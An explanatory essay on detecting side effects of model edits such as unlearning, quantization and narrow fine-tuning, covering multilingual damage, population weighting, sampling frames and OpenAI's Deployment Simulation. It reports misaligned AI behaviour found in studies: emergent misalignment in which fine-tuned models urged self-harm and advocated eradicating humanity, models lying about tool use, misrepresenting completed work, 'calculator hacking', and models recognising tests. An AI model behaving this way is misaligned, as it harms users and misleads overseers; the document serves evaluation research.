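GradDiff and NPO both did serious damage on fresh questions about related topics, but the older evaluation did not detect it. On that evaluation, GradDiff appeared completely successful because the model no longer recalled the disaster and its retention score rose. NPO's retention score almost tripled, most likely because the model memorized the retain questions. A general benchmark would not have revealed the problem either, since NPO's general-knowledge score fell by only one point. Even JensUn++ removed every fact about the shuttle that the original model had learned. The original model could identify the first letter to appear twice in "Challenger", but the model unlearned with RMU just repeated the word "Answer".

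Better retain data can help. When Peleg and colleagues trained on SUITE's training questions, GradDiff's average retention rose from 23.8 to 45.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the original model. NPO's retention did not improve.

### Closeness as a predictor

Dolgova and Stich give a mathematical reason to expect damage near the forget set. In their simplest case, a linear regression unlearns one data point, x_f, by gradient ascent, which means adjusting the model to increase its error on that point. They compare the result with retraining. The expected extra squared error on a retained point x_q is

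c · ⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. The factor c is the same for every retained point, so the damage depends on how closely x_q aligns with x_f. If all the vectors have the same length, a point with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one suffers nine times as much as a point with a similarity of 0.3.

They also analysed a method that trains on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the whole retain set. In the limit, the resulting model agrees with a retrained one on every retained example but can differ on new inputs that resemble the deleted ones. A model can therefore score perfectly on a retain set used in training and still be damaged on nearby inputs. These proofs cover linear models, and the experiments used image classifiers, but the SUITE results fit the same pattern.

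In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how the damage from unlearning in language models changes with distance from the forget set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and ran three unlearning methods on two models. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original level on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages from the same topic and 2.42 times on other topics. The order was the same for every method and model, although the other two methods did far less damage. On multiple-choice questions about the passages, accuracy after gradient ascent fell by 9.3 points for the forget set, 3.6 for the same topic and 2.9 for other topics, so the drop was almost as large for unrelated topics as for related passages outside the forget set.

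Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before unlearning. For each pair of forget set and evaluation set, they calculated

ρ = ln(perplexity ratio on the evaluation set) / ln(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

where each perplexity ratio is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before. A ρ of 0 means that the damage did not spread to the evaluation set, and a ρ of 1 means that the evaluation set suffered as much as the forget set. The average increases under gradient ascent correspond to a ρ of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. The researchers trained regression models to predict ρ from 80 features, including the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the predictions explained between 57 and 71 percent of the variation on a topic left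 out of the training data.

That is accurate enough to help an editor choose between possible forget sets or decide where to test first. But the predictor must be trained on many completed unlearning runs with the same method and model, and it predicts a rise in perplexity rather than which answers will fail. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses closeness during unlearning itself, training more often on the retained examples nearest the forget set because these are the most vulnerable.

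An input can be close to an edit in form as well as in subject. GradDiff cut accuracy from 36 to 6 percent on questions that shared only a sentence pattern with the forget set. An editor who measured distance by subject alone would put such questions far from the edit. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for this problem in models that process images as well as text. The test extracts patterns from the responses in the forget set, such as step-by-step solutions, and applies them to harmless topics.

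### Damage in pockets far from the edit

The best-known example of distant damage is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In an experiment published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the commercial model GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. A retain set of coding problems and general-knowledge questions would probably not have prompted such answers.

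Most later studies followed the original method, in which a language model grades answers to a small set of open-ended questions and the researchers report a single misalignment rate. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, EMERGE, with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test items from the same domain as the fine-tuning data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely changed, which suggests that the bad answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the misalignment.

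EMERGE measures the shift in each behaviour as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the original model's rate of bad responses and r′ is the fine-tuned model's. For example, if a model's rate of deception rises from 60 to 72 percent, the shift is 0.3.

The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Capability tests would have missed much of this. Llama-3.3-70B lost only 1.7 points on these tests despite an average shift of 0.306, and Gemma-4-31B improved slightly despite a deception shift of 0.425.

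The original eight questions also missed some changes. On average, models fine-tuned on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions, despite a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Models trained on one set of bad mathematics answers also scored 0.00, despite a shift of 0.31 in deception. Across all 104 fine-tuned models, the rate on the eight questions correlated well with the average shift (0.84), but it gave much less information about which behaviours had changed. When two models had the same rate, the largest difference between them on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what sampling noise would produce.

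Several limitations make the exact figures uncertain. Domingues and colleagues did only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, and language models graded the answers. Every model also became less coherent, by up to 26.5 percentage points, and the analysis excludes incoherent answers. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points of capability, which may explain part of its high score.

Unlearning may also leave gaps far from the forget set. Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write valid questions that an unlearned model would answer with nonsense. Between 82.3 and 98.7 percent of the questions it found received the lowest score. Automated searches like this can establish that such failures exist, but these figures aren't failure rates for any ordinary population of questions, because the search selected questions that caused failures. The researchers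 also suspect that the search stayed close to the forget set for RMU, so some of the questions may not be very distant from it.

Adding 600 of the discovered questions to the retain set and unlearning again repaired little of the damage. The average score on those questions rose only from 1.1 to 2.2 out of 10. A new search found new failures, and 87.1 percent of its questions received the lowest score. After two more rounds of repair, 91.7 percent did.

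### Damage in other languages

Many people edit and test models only in English, so they can easily miss damage in other languages. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU's questions about invented authors to cover ten languages and fine-tuned Aya-Expanse-8B on all of them. They then made the model forget two authors in one language at a time and measured perplexity on general web text. In six of the ten cases, perplexity rose most in the language used for unlearning. In the other four, it rose most in a different language: Indonesian after unlearning in English or French, Farsi after unlearning in Hindi, and Japanese after unlearning in Korean.

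With English, perplexity rose by 0.55 on average and by 0.71 in Indonesian. Farashah and colleagues report absolute increases, and languages start from different perplexities, so the order might change if the increases were measured proportionally. But an editor who tested only in English would have underestimated the harm to Indonesian.

The gap between languages was much larger in Thomas's experiments with 3-bit compression. On Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity rose to 1.35 times its original level in English, 1.60 in Spanish, 3.04 in Japanese and 4.37 in Arabic. The gap was similar on Llama-3.2-3B, where perplexity rose to 1.39 times its original level in English and 3.65 in Arabic. These figures come from only 32 texts per language.

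Compression removed a larger share of Qwen2.5-3B's advantage over guessing in Japanese (79 percent) and Korean (88 percent) than in English (58 percent). Accuracy fell by about the same number of points in all three languages (22.9 in English, 21.4 in Japanese and 21.9 in Korean), but the Japanese and Korean scores started closer to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing on this four-option test.

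Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested five compressed models on translation between English and 55 languages, scoring the results with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. A 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B lost about 2 points when translating from English into Japanese or French, but about 17 points into Bengali or Malayalam. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.3 points when translating into English from French and 9.7 points from Malayalam. Marie and Fujita note that COMET scores aren't strictly comparable across languages, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

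The cause is less clear. Thomas blames the common practice of calibrating compression on English text, where that text is used to decide how to round the weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 4-bit Llama model was compressed with BitsAndBytes, which uses no calibration text, and it still lost far more on Malayalam than on French. Marie and Fujita also found that calibrating on Bengali instead of English made almost no difference at 4 bits, although it helped at 2 bits. They observed larger losses in languages that a model translated worse before compression.

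### Edits that fail to reach other languages

An edit made with English data can fail to take effect in another language, or it can cause damage there. Suppose an editor uses English data to make a model forget a fact. The edit is incomplete if the model still gives the fact when asked for it in Hindi, and it has had a side effect if the model now fails an unrelated question in Hindi. To check for both problems, the editor needs translations of the target questions as well as unrelated questions in each language.

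Incomplete edits are common. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used AlphaEdit to insert false facts into Llama-3.1-8B in English. The new answer became more likely than the old one in 97.0 percent of cases in English, 89.6 percent in German and 54.1 percent in Urdu. Methods like AlphaEdit change what a layer outputs for particular key vectors, so an English edit affects a question in another language only to the extent that the question's key vector aligns with the edited one. By the paper's measure, the share of the update that carried over peaked at about 40 percent for German but stayed below 8 percent for Hindi and Urdu.

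Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, found similar gaps in a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script. After unlearning in one language with RMU, removal reached 90 percent in only 18 percent of the other languages. Unlearning can also fail to carry over between scripts of the same language. After unlearning with Hindi questions in Roman letters, the probability of the correct answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in the native script. Skow and colleagues also found that unlearning in every language did more damage to facts the model should have kept.

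Standard scores can fail to distinguish incomplete edits from side effects. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2-7B facts about 40 invented people in five languages, then used only English data to make it forget some of those people. The model then answered most questions in Chinese, whatever language they were in. A metric that compares answers with reference texts gave scores near zero in English, German, Korean and Russian, both for people the model was meant to forget and for people it was meant to remember.

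The Chinese answers could still contain the facts, even though those scores look like perfect forgetting and a complete loss of retained knowledge in four languages. The switch to Chinese is itself a serious side effect. Hwang and colleagues recommend distinguishing it from lost knowledge with graders that judge an answer's meaning, whatever its language.

### How averages dilute local damage

Suppose a domain accounts for 0.5 percent of a model's inputs, and an edit cuts accuracy there from 80 to 40 percent. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 0.005 × 40, or 0.2 percentage points. If overall accuracy is about 80 percent, an estimate from a random sample of 2,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/2,000), or about 0.9 points, which is more than four times the fall. The sample would contain about ten questions from the domain, and the model would answer about eight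 of them correctly before the edit and four after it. If the model received a million questions a day, the edit would cause 2,000 more wrong answers daily.

Comparing the two models question by question, as Miller recommends, reduces the standard error of the difference. It would be about 0.1 points if those four lost answers were the only changes, but edits also flip answers to other questions. At a flip rate of 12 percent, the median Singh found for compressed models, the standard error is about √(0.12/2,000), or 0.8 points, which is still four times the fall.

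A random sample of 200 questions has a 37 percent chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of containing none from a domain that makes up 0.5 percent of inputs. Retain sets are often not random samples, and a domain that nobody considered when building them may have no chance of appearing. The facts surrounding a single edited fact may account for far less than 0.5 percent of inputs, so damage near the edit target is even easier to miss. The usual remedy is to oversample rare groups. With 200 questions from the domain alone, a fall in accuracy from 80 to 40 percent would be about nine standard errors.

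### Small models and large ones

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because researchers can change their weights and afford many runs. Ko and colleagues studied unlearned models with 7 billion parameters, and the Challenger experiment used one with 3 billion. Edits may damage larger models less, because larger models store information more redundantly.

On average, this seems to be true of compression. In Marie and Fujita's tests at 4 bits, the smallest model lost up to 5 COMET points, while the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models rarely lost more than one. Thomas cites a study by Borgersen and Goodwin, who found that milder compression of Llama-3.3-70B did not harm other languages disproportionately.

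The averages hide exceptions, though. A 4-bit version of the same 70-billion-parameter model lost 0.9 points when translating into English from Polish, but 6.2 points from Zulu. Its compression method, BitsAndBytes, was competitive on models with 8 billion parameters but the worst option at 70 billion, so a method that is safe for a small model may not be for a large one. A 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues, which included models with up to 103 billion parameters, also found that compression does more harm in languages other than English, particularly those with non-Latin scripts.

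Emergent misalignment isn't limited to small models. Betley and colleagues first found it in GPT-4o. Susceptibility had no clear relationship with size among the eight models Domingues and colleagues tested, and the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, was the second most affected. The two newest models changed least, but the near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to its unusual architecture, because the fine-tuning method left part of the network untouched in 48 of its 64 layers.

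There is less evidence about how closeness to the forget set affects damage in large models. If larger models represent related topics more distinctly, Dolgova and Stich's formula would predict less damage, but their experiments don't test this. The dilution arithmetic is the same for models of any size. Large models may lose more accuracy in rare domains and languages, because they answer more of those questions correctly before an edit.

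## Which inputs "the whole distribution" means

The overall effect of an edit is a weighted average of its effects on different groups of inputs. Editors measure those effects, but they choose the weights, often without realizing it. For example, averaging over a benchmark gives each of its questions the same weight and every other input a weight of zero.

The claim that an edit "changed nothing across the whole distribution" has no definite meaning until the editor names the target population, which is the full set of inputs the claim is about, together with their weights. Two editors can agree on what an edit did to every input and still report different average effects because they are averaging over different populations.

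An input here includes everything the model receives, such as instructions, examples and earlier messages. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen3-8B by pruning, which sets some weights to zero. In one comparison, pruning half the weights lowered accuracy on Swahili questions by 23.5 percentage points when the prompt contained only a passage and a question, but by 5.5 points when it also contained one worked example. "Questions in Swahili" is therefore too vague a description of a population of inputs, because it leaves out what else the prompt contains.

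### Candidate populations

Taken literally, "all inputs" means every possible string of tokens. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so there are about 10¹⁰⁴ strings of 20 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, so an average that weights them equally measures how the model behaves on gibberish. Someone editing the model could instead claim that no string shows a change above some tolerance. That claim doesn't require weighting the strings, but no random sample can establish it, because an untested string may be an exception.

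A more practical choice is past traffic, meaning the inputs that users sent over some period, each weighted by how often it occurred. An average over this traffic converts easily into the number of bad answers that users get each day. This weighting counts every request equally and doesn't require the editor to divide inputs into groups. The editor can also check the estimate after release by measuring the same rate on new traffic.

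Users will be affected by how the edited model handles future traffic, which the editor can't sample before release. The editor uses past traffic instead, but it may not represent future traffic if a news event, a new tool or the edit itself changes users' habits.

The best argument for weighting groups equally is that traffic partly reflects how well the model already works. If a model answers badly in Swahili, few Swahili speakers will use it, and their small share of the traffic then makes further damage to its Swahili answers look unimportant. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns developers of compressed models against using a multilingual average to hide a severe failure in one language.

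Equal weights are also a problem because they depend on how the editor draws the groups. Splitting Arabic into ten dialects gives it ten times as much weight relative to each other language. Equal weights across the more than 6,500 languages would also count one with a few hundred speakers as heavily as Mandarin.

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, offer a compromise. They give language l the weight

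w_l = n_l^τ / Σ n_k^τ

where n_l is its number of speakers and the sum runs over all languages k. Setting τ to 1 weights languages by speakers, and setting it to 0 weights them equally. The choice changes which languages most need better technology. Near τ = 1 the list includes Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, in the middle it includes Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and near 0 it includes languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. *GlobalBench* (2023), a benchmark that tracks progress across languages, uses 0.4.

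### One edit, opposite verdicts

The choice of weights can determine whether an edit passes. In the main experiment by Wen and colleagues, pruning lowered accuracy by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. Suppose 99 percent of a model's questions are in English and 1 percent are in Swahili, and the editor will tolerate an average loss of up to 2 points. The table applies the formula above to the number of questions in each language.

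| Weights | English share | Swahili share | Average loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (τ = 1) | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.3 points | Pass |
| Compromise (τ = 0.4) | 86.3% | 13.7% | 3.9 points | Fail |
| Equal (τ = 0) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 11.2 points | Fail |

The verdict changes at a τ of about 0.67. The editors agree about the damage and disagree only about how much different people's losses should count, so more data would not settle the matter. If an editor publishes the results for each language, readers can apply their own weights.

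The mix of tasks can matter more than the mix of languages. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compared the damage from compression in English and in other languages for 40 combinations of task and compressed model. The difference was statistically significant in 9 of them, and 8 of those came from a single task, writing domain descriptions, where the other languages did 22.7 points worse on average. Part of that gap comes from the task itself, because answers in other languages can fail by leaving their opening words in English. For most of the other tasks, reweighting the languages would hardly have changed the result, but reweighting the tasks would have.

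Another option is to weight inputs by severity, meaning the harm a bad answer would do. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) multiplies each input type's probability by a risk weight. Suppose questions about drug doses make up 0.1 percent of traffic, and an error on one counts as much as 500 ordinary errors. Those questions then receive a third of the total weight. This directs testing towards the worst outcomes, but nobody can measure whether 500 is the right weight, and a reader who preferred 50 would give these questions only about 5 percent of the total. Severity also depends on the output, since one wrong dose may be harmless and another fatal. An editor therefore can't fully assign it before seeing the answers.

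### Sampling frames and coverage error

After choosing a target population, the editor needs something to sample from, which survey statisticians call a sampling frame. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* defines a frame as any list, material or device that identifies the members of a population and gives access to them. For a model in public use, the obvious frame is a log of past conversations.

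Coverage error is the error that arises because the frame and the target population don't match. The University of Michigan's *Coverage error*, an entry in a glossary of survey terms, lists four kinds of mismatch, which all have equivalents in a conversation log:

- The frame omits members of the population, such as conversations that users asked the company not to keep.
- The frame contains entries from outside the population, such as employees' test messages.
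- Several entries represent one member, as when the log records a message again each time the software retries it.
- One entry represents several members, as when someone removes duplicate requests and so destroys the weights.

If the frame omits a share m of the population, and the average effect of the edit is Δ_in inside the frame and Δ_out outside it, an estimate from the frame is wrong by m(Δ_in − Δ_out). Suppose a log omits 30 percent of requests, and an edit changes 1 percent of the answers in the log and 4 percent of those outside it. The edit changes 1.9 percent of all answers, but even a perfect count of the log gives 1 percent.

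Coverage also depends on when the inputs were logged, since a log from last winter omits this summer's requests. Statistics Canada advises survey designers to keep their sampling frames up to date, to define both the target population and the population they surveyed, and to report known gaps. Following the same advice would improve most reports on model edits.

A benchmark often has no sampling frame, meaning a list of the population from which its questions were drawn. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the publication by Keller and colleagues, asks evaluators to specify whether their results describe only the benchmark's questions or the wider population of similar ones, since two models may differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population.

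### Three meanings of coverage

A statement that a test has "good coverage" can refer to three separate things:

- Frame coverage is the share of the target population that the frame includes.
- Type coverage is the share of inputs whose type, such as a topic in a particular language, appears in the sample.
- Behaviour coverage is the extent to which the list of things that the graders look for includes the ways in which a model might change.

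A test can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A test on ten million logged consumer chats would include nearly every common type of consumer request, but none of the requests businesses send through their own software. If its graders looked only for hate speech, it would also miss a model that had begun to invent legal citations.

### Estimating the share of unseen types

We can estimate how much a sample has missed without knowing what is missing. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, Good (1953) published a simple method, which he credited largely to Alan Turing. If someone catches N animals at random and n₁ species appear exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately n₁/N.

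We can see why by removing each animal from the sample in turn and checking whether its species appears among the rest. If it doesn't, the animal would have been a discovery. This happens exactly when a species appears only once in the sample, so there are n₁ discoveries in N trials.

The same argument works for prompts. Suppose that type x has probability p_x and the editor draws n prompts independently. The probability that x appears exactly once is n·p_x(1 − p_x)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected number of types seen once, divided by n, is

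E[f₁]/n = Σ p_x(1 − p_x)ⁿ⁻¹

The unseen mass is the total probability of the types missing from a sample. A type is missing from n − 1 draws with probability (1 − p_x)ⁿ⁻¹, so the sum above equals the expected unseen mass after n − 1 draws. *Forking* (2026) derives the same identity for the words that can follow a given text. On average, the estimate overstates the unseen mass after n draws by at most 1/n, because it is based on one fewer draw.

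For example, suppose an editor draws 10,000 prompts at random from a log, one per conversation, and software sorts them into 2,400 clusters by topic and language. If 600 clusters contain a single prompt, the estimated unseen mass is 600/10,000, or 6 percent. At a million requests a day, about 60,000 would belong to types the editor has never tested.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces a guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz: with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

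1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true unseen mass. For 10,000 prompts and 95 percent confidence, this is about 5.1 points, so the true figure lies between roughly 1 and 11 percent. With 100,000 prompts the margin would be 1.6 points. The guarantee holds for any distribution of types, so it is often looser than necessary.

The estimated unseen mass depends heavily on how prompts are clustered into types. It will approach 100 percent if every difference in wording creates a new cluster, because almost every prompt will then be unique, and it may be close to zero if the clusters separate only languages. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the same statistic and notes that clustering by wording inflates it by keeping paraphrases apart. For model edits, a useful cluster groups prompts that an edit would probably affect in the same way. The editor should choose the clustering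 rule before looking at the estimate.

A single example is also a very weak test of a type. Pal and colleagues therefore extend the idea to the total probability of types with fewer than some minimum number of examples. They grouped 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code and found that about 95 percent of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples. In motion-sensor data, splitting 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 types and increased the share of probability in types with too few examples.

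The Good–Turing estimate measures how well a random sample covers the types of input in the frame. It doesn't account for requests that a log omits, and it isn't valid for a retain set that someone wrote by hand, because that isn't a random sample. It also doesn't measure damage. If unseen types make up 6 percent of inputs, damage to them could lower overall accuracy by anywhere from 0 to 6 points.

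### Deployment Simulation

The most thorough published attempt to test a model on its real input population is OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026). The method takes a conversation with an existing model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has a candidate model write the next reply. The researchers choose the cutting points by sampling user messages uniformly at random, so common kinds of conversation appear as often as they do in the log. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders then count how often each known kind occurs. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real replies to see how accurate the forecasts were.

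The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. Some conversations supplied the starting points for simulations, and others supplied the real rates used to check the forecasts.

The sample covers only part of ChatGPT's traffic. It includes only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and only their conversations with model versions that reason before answering. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, enterprise accounts, requests from other companies' software, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. They applied the same exclusions to the real traffic they used to check the forecasts. An accurate forecast is therefore evidence only about the filtered traffic, which leaves out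 conversations such as those in which a law firm uploads contracts.

The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool. Both frame coverage and behaviour coverage were therefore limited, although the audit could add behaviours to the list.

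#### How accurate the forecasts were

Across three successive releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92 percent). OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that previously caused misbehaviour, was right in 7 (54 percent).

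The gap is smaller when small changes also count, with 20 of 27 predictions correct against 16. Three of the existing test's six errors in the main comparison were about extremist content. The test found no failures on that content in any model, so it predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

Deployment Simulation was less successful at forecasting the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared its forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 others. Grouping the behaviours this way favours the simulation, because the first group contains only cases where assuming no change is bound to be wrong, and nobody can identify those cases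 before release.

The table shows a few of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools almost exactly matched the actual threefold increase. The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, and assuming no change would have been much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 releases.

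Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance, but they improved the simulation after the model's release and filed new forecasts before looking at the real rates. They later corrected errors in the data for both baselines. They report all three versions and say readers should not treat the final comparison with the existing test (p = 0.047) as confirmatory.

#### Where the errors came from

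A forecast can fail because users send different inputs or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate these causes, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. If F is the original forecast, S is the rate in this second simulation and P is the real rate, then

F/P = (F/S) × (S/P)

The ratio F/S isolates the effect of the change in conversations, because F and S use the same model and simulation. The ratio S/P isolates the effect of simulating the environment, because S and P use conversations from the same release. The errors from these two sources can partly cancel.

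The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service. They have since fixed that software. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search or a file may return something different when the simulation repeats a request.

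Input shift still matters. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within a single release than between releases, though changes to the system's instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent traffic. A larger change in what users can do with a model could cause a larger input shift than any in these releases.

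Real conversations also avoid the problem that models can recognize many written tests as tests. When asked to judge, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9 percent of the items in each group of traditional tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, results on those items are weak evidence of its behaviour towards users.

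The method can't find behaviours that are too rare for the sample. OpenAI says the practical limit for measuring a rate is about one in 200,000 messages. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour had a stated detection limit of about 0.003 percent, assuming it detects anything that occurs at least ten times.

### WildChat as a public frame

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its logs. The best-known public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. WildChat is an imperfect sample of today's traffic because it is old and includes only volunteers' chats.

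Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then used the replies to forecast how often the models would misbehave. These forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent.

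*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. WildChat conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though they are older than the behaviour. But the forecasts had a wide range of errors, with 95 percent falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

The forecasts were worst for six behaviours connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. These behaviours include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report that the multiplicative errors were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and in 3 percent the user only said hello. The true rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is less common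 than in Codex, so the results don't show how WildChat would perform on mostly agentic traffic.

Outsiders also can't read the private reasoning of most commercial models. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for the misaligned behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and the forecasts for concealed uncertainty worsened most. An outside group could therefore use WildChat to look for large side effects on ordinary conversation, but it would need other inputs for tool use and coding.

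### Comparing an original and an edited model

Deployment Simulation predicts how often one new model will misbehave. A check for side effects compares two models, which is easier in some ways. The editor can run both models on the same conversations in the same environment, so some errors cancel. For instance, if the simulation halves the rate of a behaviour for both models, real rates of 20 and 40 per 100,000 appear as 10 and 20. The measured difference is half the real one, but the editor can still see that the edit doubled the rate.

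To get this benefit, the editor has to generate new replies with both models. Comparing the edited model's new replies with the original model's logged replies would mix the effect of the edit with any difference between the simulation and the live service. Generating several replies to each input also measures how often each model's replies to the same input differ.

Errors in the simulated tools don't always cancel when the two models are compared. If the simulated browser never fails, the comparison will miss any change in how the model handles a failed search. Simulated tools can also favour the original model. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and a second language model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. When the simulator had no extra information, its sessions passed as real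 11.6 percent of the time. When it had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, about the level of guessing. But the original session helps less when the edited model takes a different path, so the tools may be less realistic for the edited model when the edit has changed its behaviour.

Another limitation is that the method replaces only one reply. The earlier replies in each conversation came from the original model or a predecessor, whereas users of the edited model will have whole conversations with it. A slight change of tone in each reply might gradually alter what users ask, and a single replaced reply would not show this. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were estimating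 rates of misbehaviour rather than small differences between two models.

The comparison should also exclude any logged questions that the edit was meant to affect, because otherwise successful edits would count as damage. The editor can remove these questions using the list of intended changes written before the edit.

Traffic contains few questions about facts close to the edited one, so it is a poor sampling frame on its own for measuring damage there. When no single frame covers a population, Statistics Canada recommends combining several. An editor could estimate what most users will notice from recent traffic, then add a list of facts and sentence patterns close to the edit and a separate set of inputs for each rare language or domain. Each of these sources needs its own stated weights, because averaging all the results together would again leave the target population undefined.

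## Sampling designs that reach rare domains and languages

Suppose that fifty rare languages share 1 percent of a model's traffic equally, and that an edit breaks half of the model's answers in one of them. The editor has a log of past requests and can afford to test 10,000 prompts. The obvious plan is a simple random sample, in which every set of 10,000 prompts from the log has the same chance of selection. Each rare language accounts for 0.02 percent of the traffic, so the sample will contain about two prompts in each. The probability that any one prompt is in the damaged language and gets a broken answer is 0.0002 × 0.5, or 0.0001. The probability that the whole sample shows no such failure is therefore

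(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Even if a failure appears, the editor will struggle to recognize it as a sign of damage. Singh's median flip rate for compressed models was 12 percent. If this edit flips answers at that rate everywhere, about 12 of the sample's roughly 100 rare-language prompts will flip anyway, and one more will make no visible difference.

The editor could instead take 40 prompts from each rare language, 2,000 in all, and the other 8,000 from the common languages. The chance that all 40 answers in the damaged language are intact is then 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The damage would also be easy to distinguish from ordinary flips, because about 20 answers would break, compared with the five or so that would flip in an undamaged language. If the edit broke only 10 percent of the answers in a language, 40 prompts would still include at least one failure 98.5 percent of the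 time, but the editor would need more prompts to distinguish the damage from ordinary flips.

### Stratified sampling

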